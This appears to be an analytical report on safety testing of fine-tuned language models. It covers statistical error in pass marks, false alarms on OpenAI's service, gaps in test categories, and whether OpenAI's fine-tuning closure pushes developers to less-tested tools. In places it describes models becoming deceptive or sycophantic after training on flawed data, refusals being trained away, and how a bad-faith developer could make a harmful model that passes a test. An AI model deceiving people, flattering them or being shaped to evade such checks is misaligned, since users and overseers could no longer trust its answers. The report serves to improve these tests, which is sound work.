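Fraser and colleagues studied how much a safety score depends on chance. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral on 14,624 examples from either Dolly or Alpaca, making five passes through the data and saving a copy of the model after each pass. They ran each job with five different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random parts of training. Including the copies from a further experiment, which trained Llama on its own answers, they had 150 to test.

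Each copy responded to 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a public test with ten requests for each of 44 kinds of harm. A judging model then labeled each response as compliant or not.

A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely word. Fraser's group tested the models at 0 and at 0.7, which is closer to normal use. At 0.7, five tests of the same model gave different scores, and the scores varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. The widest gap between seeds was among Llama models trained on Dolly for four passes, where scores ranged from 73% to 82%.

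Nine points is a large gap. If each answer were an independent toss of a weighted coin, the highest and lowest of five scores would typically differ by four or five points. Fraser's group picked the widest gap from many comparisons, which exaggerates it, but the training runs probably did produce models that differed in safety.

Asking more questions reduces the measurement error caused by chance in a model's answers. But chance in training changes the model itself, so no amount of testing one model will show how safe the next one is. If the shop's developer retrains her chatbot every month on a slightly longer file, the platform should test each new version.

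Fraser's figures don't show how often a commercial test would be wrong, because her models complied with most harmful requests after training, whereas a hosted model may comply with almost none at the start. SORRY-Bench would also be far too coarse for a service that sets a pass mark in each category. It has only ten requests per category, so a single answer moves a category's score by ten percentage points.

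*The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a test that takes only one answer to each request misclassifies 7.6% of requests, because the model might have responded differently on another try. Taking three answers raises agreement modestly, to 95%. Answers are steadier at temperature 0, where they flip between refusal and compliance on 7.8% of requests, compared with 19.4% at temperature 1.

Steadier results aren't necessarily more accurate, though. In Fraser's experiments, the Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, so a test at 0 could make a chatbot look safer than it would be in use. A platform should test a model at the temperature its customers will use.

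### An invented pass mark

OpenAI and Microsoft don't publish the numbers needed to work out how often their tests make mistakes. An invented example gives some idea of how a pass mark behaves. Suppose a platform asks 100 harmful questions in a category and blocks a model that gives more than five harmful answers. If *p* is the model's true harmful-answer rate, the chance of a block is

$$P(\text{blocked}) = \sum_{k=6}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{100-k}$$

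A model with a true rate of 3% is comfortably within the limit, but the platform would still block it about 8% of the time. A model with a true rate of 8% is well over the limit and would pass about 18% of the time. A longer test with the same 5% limit makes far fewer mistakes:

| True harmful-answer rate | Chance of a block: 100 questions, limit of 5 | Chance of a block: 400 questions, limit of 20 |
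|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 1% |
| 8% | 82% | 99% |
| 12% | 98.5% | Over 99.9% |

Using many categories makes false alarms more likely, because a model has to pass in all of them. With 13 categories like this one, and independent results, a model with a true rate of 3% in each would fail at least one of them about two-thirds of the time:

$$1-(1-0.081)^{13}\approx 0.67$$

With 400 questions per category, this falls to about 13%. It would also be lower if results in different categories tended to rise and fall together. Real platforms presumably use looser limits to avoid this problem, but looser limits let more unsafe models through.

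Errors by the judging model can do even more damage. Suppose the judge catches every harmful answer but also marks 3% of the safe ones as harmful. The model whose true rate of harmful answers is 3% then appears to have a rate of 5.9%, and its chance of failing a single category of 100 questions rises from 8% to 54%. Asking more questions wouldn't help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. The platform would have to check a sample of the judge's decisions by hand.

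### When a harmless file fails

Developers on OpenAI's forum have described several apparent false alarms. People whose models pass rarely write about it, so these threads can show what goes wrong but not how often.

In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer reports training GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into plans for analyzing it. The model failed the safety test. The developer then retrained on an older dataset, using the same seed and settings that had previously produced a passing model, and the new model failed too. Someone replied in the thread that OpenAI "has rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again" and suggested waiting a day or two before retrying a rejected job.

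The reply doesn't explain what had gone wrong, but it implies that OpenAI was at fault. A change in either the test or the training system could have caused the problem. It could also have been chance, since Microsoft warns customers of its own service that the same seed and settings may occasionally give different results.

Sometimes the test itself breaks down. For the customer who posted the job log, training finished, but the refusal check then hit an internal error three times and the whole job failed. Four other customers described the same problem, and two of them had tried several unrelated datasets. Withholding a model is the safe choice when its test can't finish, but these customers lost their work for reasons that had nothing to do with their data.

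Other developers never reach the model test, because OpenAI also scans training files. The developer who started the thread *Fine-tuning blocked* had a file rejected as unsafe, although OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged nothing in it at a very strict setting. OpenAI had accepted the same file for fine-tuning GPT-3.5. The developer insists that the content was clean, but the other posters could not check this.

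A scan of the data can also block examples that a developer adds to make her model safer. In the thread about the broken test, one participant warns that OpenAI's scan may reject a file because it contains refusals of bad requests. This is one person's account, but it is plausible, because these examples include the harmful requests themselves, and a crude scanner might flag the request without accounting for the refusal.

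False alarms also lead developers to try again without changing anything. In the invented test with 100 questions, a model with a true rate of 8% has an 18% chance of passing. If a developer trains it five times and the true rate stays the same, the chance of at least one pass is about 63%. She could be acting in good faith, because if she had read the forum, she might reasonably assume that the first failure was a glitch. A platform could guard against this by combining the results of near-identical jobs instead of judging each one separately.

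### What the categories leave out

OpenAI's categories mostly describe what a harmful piece of text contains. A fine-tuned model can do harm in other ways.

OpenAI's test categories cover emergent misalignment only in part. A model that praises Nazis should fail on hate or propaganda. But when Domingues and colleagues trained models on flawed data, deception and made-up facts both increased, and OpenAI has no category for either. Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o on insecure code through OpenAI's service and could then put questions to the misaligned model. Unless OpenAI had exempted them from its test, the model must have passed.

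Sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, is missing too. Suppose the furniture shop trained its staff to keep customers happy, and its log is full of replies that begin by agreeing with the customer. A customer asks whether a bunk bed with a cracked rail is fine for one more night, and clearly hopes it is. A chatbot that agrees has said nothing hateful, sexual or illegal. A tester could detect this by asking the same question twice, with the customer hoping for opposite answers, and checking whether the advice changes.

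For an ordinary business, the most important omission is probably bad advice in its own field. If staff have often told shoppers that they needn't fix a tall chest of drawers to the wall, the chatbot may repeat this to the parents of a toddler. OpenAI's advice category might cover this, but a general test is unlikely to include a question about chests of drawers. Tests for particular professions exist, and Fraser and colleagues mention one made up of harmful medical requests, but it checks whether a model refuses those requests, not whether its answers to ordinary patients are correct.

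A model can also act through software. OpenAI lets customers train models to make function calls, the structured commands a chatbot can use to look up an order or issue a refund. A command that cancels the wrong person's order contains nothing offensive, so a test that checks only the text would not flag it. To catch the error, someone would have to run the chatbot against a mock order system and check what it did.

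Pass marks also count harmful answers without measuring how bad they are, so two models with the same count could pose quite different risks. Fraser's group scored the toxicity of answers to requests for hate speech, using a Google tool with a scale from 0 to 1. The Mistral models' answers became more toxic after training on Dolly. The average score stayed fairly low, at about 0.3, but some answers were highly toxic. The Llama models complied with more requests as training went on, but the toxicity of their answers stayed about the same.

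And someone acting in bad faith can deliberately produce a harmful model that passes a test of this kind.

Customers could cover some of these gaps with their own evaluations, but OpenAI has scheduled Evals, the platform it built for this, to shut down on November 30, 2026. It points customers to another product, Promptfoo.

### The case for a crude test

These gaps make it risky to treat a pass as proof of safety, but the test is still worth running. All five models that Qi and colleagues trained on harmless data had harmful-answer rates of at least 12%. A model with a 12% rate in one category would pass the hypothetical 100-question test 1.5% of the time. At 20%, it would pass about once in 50,000 times. Fraser's Llama models, with rates above 70%, would have no realistic chance of passing.

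So a crude test separates badly damaged models from the rest even when the judge is imperfect and the limit is somewhat arbitrary. On a service without such a test, those models go straight to the public unless the developer thinks to test them, and few of the model cards that Han and Takahashi collected showed any sign that the developer had done so.

How much a false alarm sets a developer back depends on what the platform does next. A developer with a safe chatbot may lose a week if the platform refuses to release the model, but only an hour if it tests the model again with more questions. A first test can be fairly strict when a borderline result leads only to a longer test.

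### Building a better test

A useful first change would be to compare each model with the original on the same questions. A fixed limit of five can hide a clear decline. Suppose the original gave no harmful answers to the 100 questions and the fine-tuned model gives five. It passes. But if fine-tuning had made no difference, each of those five changes would have been equally likely to go in either direction, and the chance that all five would be for the worse is only

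$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{5}=\tfrac{1}{32}\approx 3\%$$

Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original also protects developers from blame for faults they didn't cause. OpenAI's violence category covers any content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury", which would include an ordinary crime story. If the original model also writes crime stories, the developer's training file isn't the reason the fine-tuned model does.

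Further testing is most valuable for models near the limit. In the invented example, a platform could release models with no more than one harmful answer out of 100, block those with more than ten, and test the rest with another 300 questions. New questions are better than repeating the old ones because they also reduce the effect of an unlucky selection. Repeating a question still helps show whether a particular harmful answer was a fluke.

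The test should match the conditions in which customers will use the model. Microsoft tells customers to use the same system message (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) that they used in training, because the model may otherwise behave unexpectedly. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI explains which system message its safety test uses. Dubiński and colleagues found models that misbehaved only with certain system messages, so the platform should take the message from the customer's training file and test the model both with and without it.

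The test could also base its questions on the rest of the file. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an AI agent the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned model, and had it score the risk of each job. The best version flagged 56.2% of deliberately harmful jobs while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. That false-alarm rate comes from repeated audits of just five harmless models, and the study didn't look at accidental damage, so the results may not carry over to the shop. The approach is still promising, because an agent that had read a file full of fish recipes could test the model with questions about fish.

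Platforms should publish their thresholds, the number of questions in each category and the judge's error rate. Outsiders could then calculate how often the test fails, and a developer would know whether her model had exceeded the limit by one answer or by fifty. Platforms should keep the questions secret and change them from time to time, because people might train their models to pass, but knowing that the limit is five in a hundred doesn't help much without the questions. Privacy isn't a serious obstacle. Microsoft avoids storing customers' training data with its evaluation results, and it could give each customer her model's scores without changing that.

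A failed test should also lead to a repair. Microsoft tells the developer to review her training data and resubmit the job, and OpenAI also leaves the repair to her. But the shop's developer could reread four hundred polite exchanges about sofas and find nothing wrong. The platform is much better placed to fix the model. It could blend the new weights with some of the original ones, which Kim and colleagues found reduced harmful answers without retraining. If that didn't work, it could retrain the model with a lower learning rate or with its own safety examples, which would also avoid the problem of scanners rejecting refusals. After each attempt, it would also need to test for over-refusal.

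The platform needs the developer's help to detect or repair mistakes about the shop's own business. Although she can't write good questions about biological weapons, she could easily write twenty about refunds, delivery dates and wall brackets. She should take the correct answers from the law and the manufacturers' instructions, because the staff's old replies may contain the errors she needs to find. Twenty questions are too few to reliably find a rare mistake, since a chatbot that gets 14% of such questions wrong still has a 5% chance of answering them all correctly. But if the staff made the same mistake hundreds of times, the chatbot will probably make it nearly every time, so one question about it may be enough.

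## Do limits on access prevent harm or move developers to other tools?

Most limits on access are better at stopping repeated misuse than at preventing accidents. A well-meaning developer can accidentally weaken her model's refusals with a single training job, which most limits allow. Closing a fine-tuning service prevents such accidents there, but its customers may move to tools with fewer protections. OpenAI will stop accepting fine-tuning jobs in January 2027, and nobody seems to have published figures on where its customers are going. Many will probably write better prompts instead, which doesn't change the model's weights. The effect on safety depends on how many of the others move to tools that don't test the finished model.

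### Caps and blocks

A cap limits how many jobs or requests a customer can submit in a given period. Its main safety use is to slow down repeated attempts. In the invented test with 100 questions, a model with a true harmful-answer rate of 8% was likely to pass at least once in five attempts. If the platform allowed only two attempts a month, the developer's chance of a pass in the first month would be about 33%. But a cap doesn't help the furniture shop's web developer if her first model has lost its refusals and she never tries again.

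Thinking Machines Lab, which runs the fine-tuning service Tinker, reserves the right to "throttle, limit, suspend or terminate" a customer's access without notice. Its terms don't commit it to any particular number of jobs. In Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, a guide to its Foundry platform, the numerical limits on a job mostly concern the training file, which must contain at least 10 examples and be smaller than 512 MB. These numerical limits make jobs practical to run but don't make the resulting models safer.

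OpenAI has a limit that is more clearly about safety, though it applies to people who use its models, not people who train them. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organization repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organization's access to the model. It also encourages businesses to attach an identifier to each of their users, so it can block one person instead of the whole business. It currently may block people for risky or suspicious activity in biology or chemistry.

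This could protect the furniture shop from losing its chatbot because of one bad customer, but it wouldn't show the shop that fine-tuning had made the chatbot more willing to write insults.

### Identity checks and vetting

An identity check makes it harder for a blocked user to return under another name. OpenAI asks businesses to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts. The furniture shop could easily prove its identity, but the platform would learn nothing about the shop's model from that.

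Vetting is a stricter limit because it can deny a customer access altogether. Tinker started with a waitlist in October 2025. BGR's *Tinker Is Thinking Machines Lab's First AI Product* described the waitlist as vetting that could help prevent abuse, although new services also use waitlists to manage demand. It lasted only about two months. Thinking Machines Lab announced in *Tinker* that "Everybody can use Tinker now", and SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025) reported that the service opened fully on December 12.

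Thinking Machines Lab still sees a role for vetting when models are more dangerous. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes giving vetted cybersecurity teams early access to fine-tuning so they can build defenses before a model's wider release. OpenAI has a special access program for life scientists who need a less restricted version of its services.

These programs try to determine whether the company can trust someone with dangerous capabilities. To prevent accidents, a platform would instead have to determine whether customers can tell if training has damaged their models. If a customer can't, the platform has to turn her away or test her model for her, and if it can test her model, it has less need to vet her.

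### A second person

In Microsoft Foundry, someone with the "User" role can train a model, but only an "Owner", or someone given specific permission, can deploy it. Of the limits that still allow fine-tuning, this one is the most likely to catch an accident, because a second person has to decide that the model is ready. At a bank, that person might ask to see safety results.

But the second person needs useful information to review. Foundry's charts show the model's loss and how accurately it predicts the words in the training file. A model can do well on both and still have stopped refusing many requests it used to refuse. Microsoft's compulsory safety test reports only whether a model passed, so an Owner can't see whether it passed easily or barely.

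Customers can also remove the separation. A company can create a custom role that lets one person both train and deploy, and an Owner can turn on automatic deployment, which releases an OpenAI model as soon as training succeeds. A small business may not have a second person anyway. The furniture shop's web developer probably opened the account herself, so she would be approving her own work.

### OpenAI's closure

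OpenAI told developers on May 7, 2026, that it was restricting self-serve fine-tuning, which lets customers start training jobs on their own. The table shows when OpenAI stops accepting new jobs and when it retires the fine-tuned models. The October retirement dates come from OpenAI's earlier schedule.

| Date | What ends |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | New jobs for organizations that have never fine-tuned a model |
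| July 2, 2026 | New jobs for organizations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| October 23, 2026 | Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini |
| January 6, 2027 | New jobs for all remaining customers |
| January 14, 2027 | Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini |

Existing fine-tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. For the newest ones, that happens only eight days after the last new fine-tuning jobs. Some customers may be able to keep their models running longer by arranging dedicated capacity. For everyone else, it appears that fine-tuned models will stop running on OpenAI's own service on January 14.

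OpenAI told developers by email that it was ending self-serve fine-tuning because its newer models are "much better at following instructions and formats" (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). It added that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that it sees fewer uses that require fine-tuning. OpenAI did not give safety as a reason, so any effect on safety is a side effect.

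The reason is plausible, but OpenAI's own choices may have contributed to the falling demand. A customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* points out that only GPT-4.1 models were available for ordinary fine-tuning. By then, OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5. Businesses had to choose between customizing an old model and prompting a much better one, so some may have given up fine-tuning even though they still wanted it. Another participant disputes that prices are falling and complains of "huge hikes" for new models in 2026. A third guesses that OpenAI needs the computing power for other things.

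### Prompts instead of training

The safest thing a displaced customer can do is write a prompt. The furniture shop could describe its style in a page of instructions and add twenty of its best exchanges as examples. This doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't cause the damage that fine-tuning does. (If the examples include wrong answers about refund rights, the chatbot may still copy them.)

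This has become more practical as models have come to accept longer prompts. The shop's four hundred exchanges come to 200,000 tokens, at 500 tokens each. Inkling, an open-weight model that Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, accepts up to a million tokens. Sending the whole log with every customer message would be wasteful, but twenty exchanges take only 10,000 tokens. Microsoft still recommends fine-tuning for customers who want shorter prompts, faster answers or more examples than a prompt can hold. A shop that gets a few dozen customer messages a day has little need for these advantages.

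OpenAI is also steering its customers toward prompting. It recommends replacing all four models that retire in January with GPT-6 Luna, which customers use without fine-tuning. Developers often follow a vendor's recommendations, so many will presumably try prompting first.

Some people in the industry think most developers have already moved on from fine-tuning. Sawers quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, who says a small elite trains models more than ever, while everyone else now improves the prompts, tools and tests around a model. The consultant Rinat Abdullin considers fine-tuning too expensive, risky and slow compared with the alternatives. These are informed opinions, but they come without usage figures, and Arize sells software for monitoring AI applications. Sawers writes for Tessl, which has products for the work that would replace fine-tuning.

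### The pull of open-weight models

Customers who still want to fine-tune have many options. Microsoft offers fine-tuning for several of the same OpenAI models and for open-weight models such as Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. Google and Amazon offer fine-tuning too, and Tinker accepts everyone. A developer can also download a model and train it herself.

Open-weight models are becoming more popular with businesses. In a November 2026 report from the House Homeland Security Committee, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees write that startups and Fortune 500 companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, customizable and competitive with the leading American systems. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) similarly describes growing demand for cheaper models that companies can adapt.

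Airbnb, one of the committees' examples, is doing roughly what the furniture shop wants to do, but on a much larger scale. It told investigators that it runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One model helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another, which Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) identifies as fine-tuned, summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls.

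But OpenAI's closure did not drive Airbnb away. In October 2025, seven months before OpenAI announced the closure, Airbnb's chief executive said the company favored Qwen over ChatGPT for customer service because it was "fast and cheap", according to The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025). The wider trend toward Chinese models also started before the closure. In September 2025, 63% of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face were built on Chinese models, according to a Stanford analysis described in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*.

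The committees' other examples don't show displacement either. DoorDash's engineers have downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and Anysphere built the main model in its Cursor coding tool on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Both companies employ many engineers and chose open-weight models for their price and flexibility. Neither resembles a small business that lost access to a hosted service and had no other option.

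Small businesses could be making the same move unnoticed. The chairmen point out that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Outsiders learned which model Cursor, a famous coding tool, used only after an independent developer identified it, so nobody is likely to notice which model runs a furniture shop's chatbot.

### Protections elsewhere

Safety depends on which protections are already in place when a customer starts using a tool. The table shows which ones the furniture shop would get by default.

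| Where the shop could go | Safety steps it would get by default |
|---|---|
| An ordinary model with a prompt | The model's original safety training, unchanged |
| Microsoft, OpenAI's models | A scan of the training file and a compulsory test |
| Microsoft, open-weight models | Unclear, since Microsoft's account of the test names only OpenAI's models |
| Google Cloud | Filters available for answers, but no compulsory test described |
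| Amazon Nova Forge | A filter on answers, which customers need approval to loosen |
| Together AI | A format check, but no safety test described |
| Tinker | Possible monitoring, but no safety test in the terms |
| Its own machines | Whatever the training software includes |

A developer who moves from OpenAI to the same kind of model at Microsoft loses little protection, but one who moves to a service that specializes in open-weight models could end up with much less.

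Thinking Machines Lab makes a good case that even these services are safer than handing out weights. It writes that the provider "can monitor usage, maintain guardrails, and revoke access". But these powers help only if the provider uses them, and Tinker's terms don't oblige the company to monitor anyone. The company may also let customers download the weights of open models they have fine-tuned, and it can't control how customers use those weights after that.

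The customer also carries most of the legal risk. She agrees to cover Thinking Machines Lab's losses if someone brings a claim over her fine-tuning. In most cases, the company's liability to her is limited to what she paid in the previous twelve months or $100, whichever is greater. A small business could easily accept these terms without realizing that it had become responsible for checking the model's refusals.

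A developer can't rely on the original model's safety record after customizing it. Thinking Machines Lab tested Inkling extensively, with help from four outside organizations, and its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports a score of 98.6% on StrongREJECT, a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests. But the company accepts that refusals aren't a durable safeguard in an open-weight model, because people can train them away. It is referring to deliberate removal, but a beginner can also weaken refusals by accident. The company therefore advises developers to run their own safety evaluations and add filters and monitoring, which is sound advice for those with the time and skill to follow it.

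Free training software could include safety steps by default, as Qi and colleagues proposed, but no published audit seems to have checked how many popular programs do. Indirect evidence suggests the number is small. If a widely used program automatically tested each model's refusals, many developers would presumably publish the results, but few of the model cards that Han and Takahashi examined described any safety aim or measure.

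### When a closure backfires

Let *d* be the share of a closed service's customers who go on to fine-tune somewhere else. Let *u*<sub>closed</sub> be the share of fine-tuned models on the old service that reached the public in an unsafe state, and *u*<sub>elsewhere</sub> the same share at the places customers move to. If each customer has one model, closing the service reduces the number of unsafe models only if

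$$d\,u_{\text{elsewhere}} < u_{\text{closed}}$$

Suppose a service with 1,000 customers closes. It had a decent test, so only 2% of its models, or 20 in all, were unsafe. Suppose also that the rate elsewhere, without a test, is 20%. If 50 customers move there, they will release about 10 unsafe models, half as many as before. If 150 move, they will release about 30, more than before. The break-even point is 100 customers, or 10%.

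With these invented rates, closing the service would reduce the number of unsafe models only if more than 90% of its customers gave up fine-tuning. But if everyone who left moved to a service with an equally good test, the closure could not increase that number.

The optimistic view is that the customers who give up fine-tuning are mostly the ones at risk. A developer with one afternoon will take the easiest route, and writing a prompt is easier than learning a new platform. Those who keep fine-tuning will tend to have a strong reason and some expertise, which fits Voss's description of an elite that trains its own models. On this view, *d* is small and the people it includes can look after themselves.

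The pessimistic view is that developers will move to other tools, because fine-tuning elsewhere is no longer difficult. Tinker has no waitlist, and a coding agent can now run a whole training job on an open-weight model for someone who has never done it before. A small business that can't afford the newest models may also find that a cheap open-weight model works only after fine-tuning. Researchers have seen the clearest damage from fine-tuning on harmless data in this kind of model, and the business would probably use it without a compulsory test.

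The optimistic view seems more likely for a business like the furniture shop, because current models can follow a house style from instructions and a few examples. But the calculation shows that even a little displacement might cancel the benefit, and the gap between the two rates of unsafe models is unknown. The published experiments can't show what share of real customers' models are unsafe, because they measure how often particular models give harmful answers.

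### Figures that would settle the question

OpenAI could answer much of this question from its own records. It knows which organizations were using fine-tuned models in April 2026, and it could count how many now send a similar volume of requests to an ordinary model. Those customers have probably switched from fine-tuning to prompting. If an organization's requests have stopped, it may have moved to another company or shut down its product, and OpenAI would have to ask which.

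If customers who kept their access after July still ran fewer and fewer fine-tuning jobs, that would support OpenAI's claim that people need fine-tuning less. Job counts from before October 14 are the most informative, because OpenAI announced that day that it would retire the remaining models in January. After that, hardly anyone had a reason to train one.

Companies such as Together AI and Thinking Machines Lab could publish their weekly numbers of new customers. OpenAI's closure happens in stages, which helps to separate its effect from general growth. Jumps in sign-ups after each of May 7, July 2 and January 6 would be hard to explain by anything other than the closure.

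Download counts are a poor measure of how much a model is used. DoorDash's engineers downloaded or evaluated many models, and a download for a quick trial counts the same as one for a product with a million users. Spending is also a poor measure, since Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators they had paid Chinese model developers nothing. To find small businesses that train models on their own machines, researchers would probably have to survey OpenAI's former customers and ask what they use now and whether anyone has tested it.

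Even a perfect count of which developers moved to which tools would not show how often models are unsafe on services that test them and on services that don't. OpenAI could publish the share of jobs that failed its test, which would show how often the test stops a model. Services without a test could ask a random sample of customers for permission to send their models a few hundred harmful requests.
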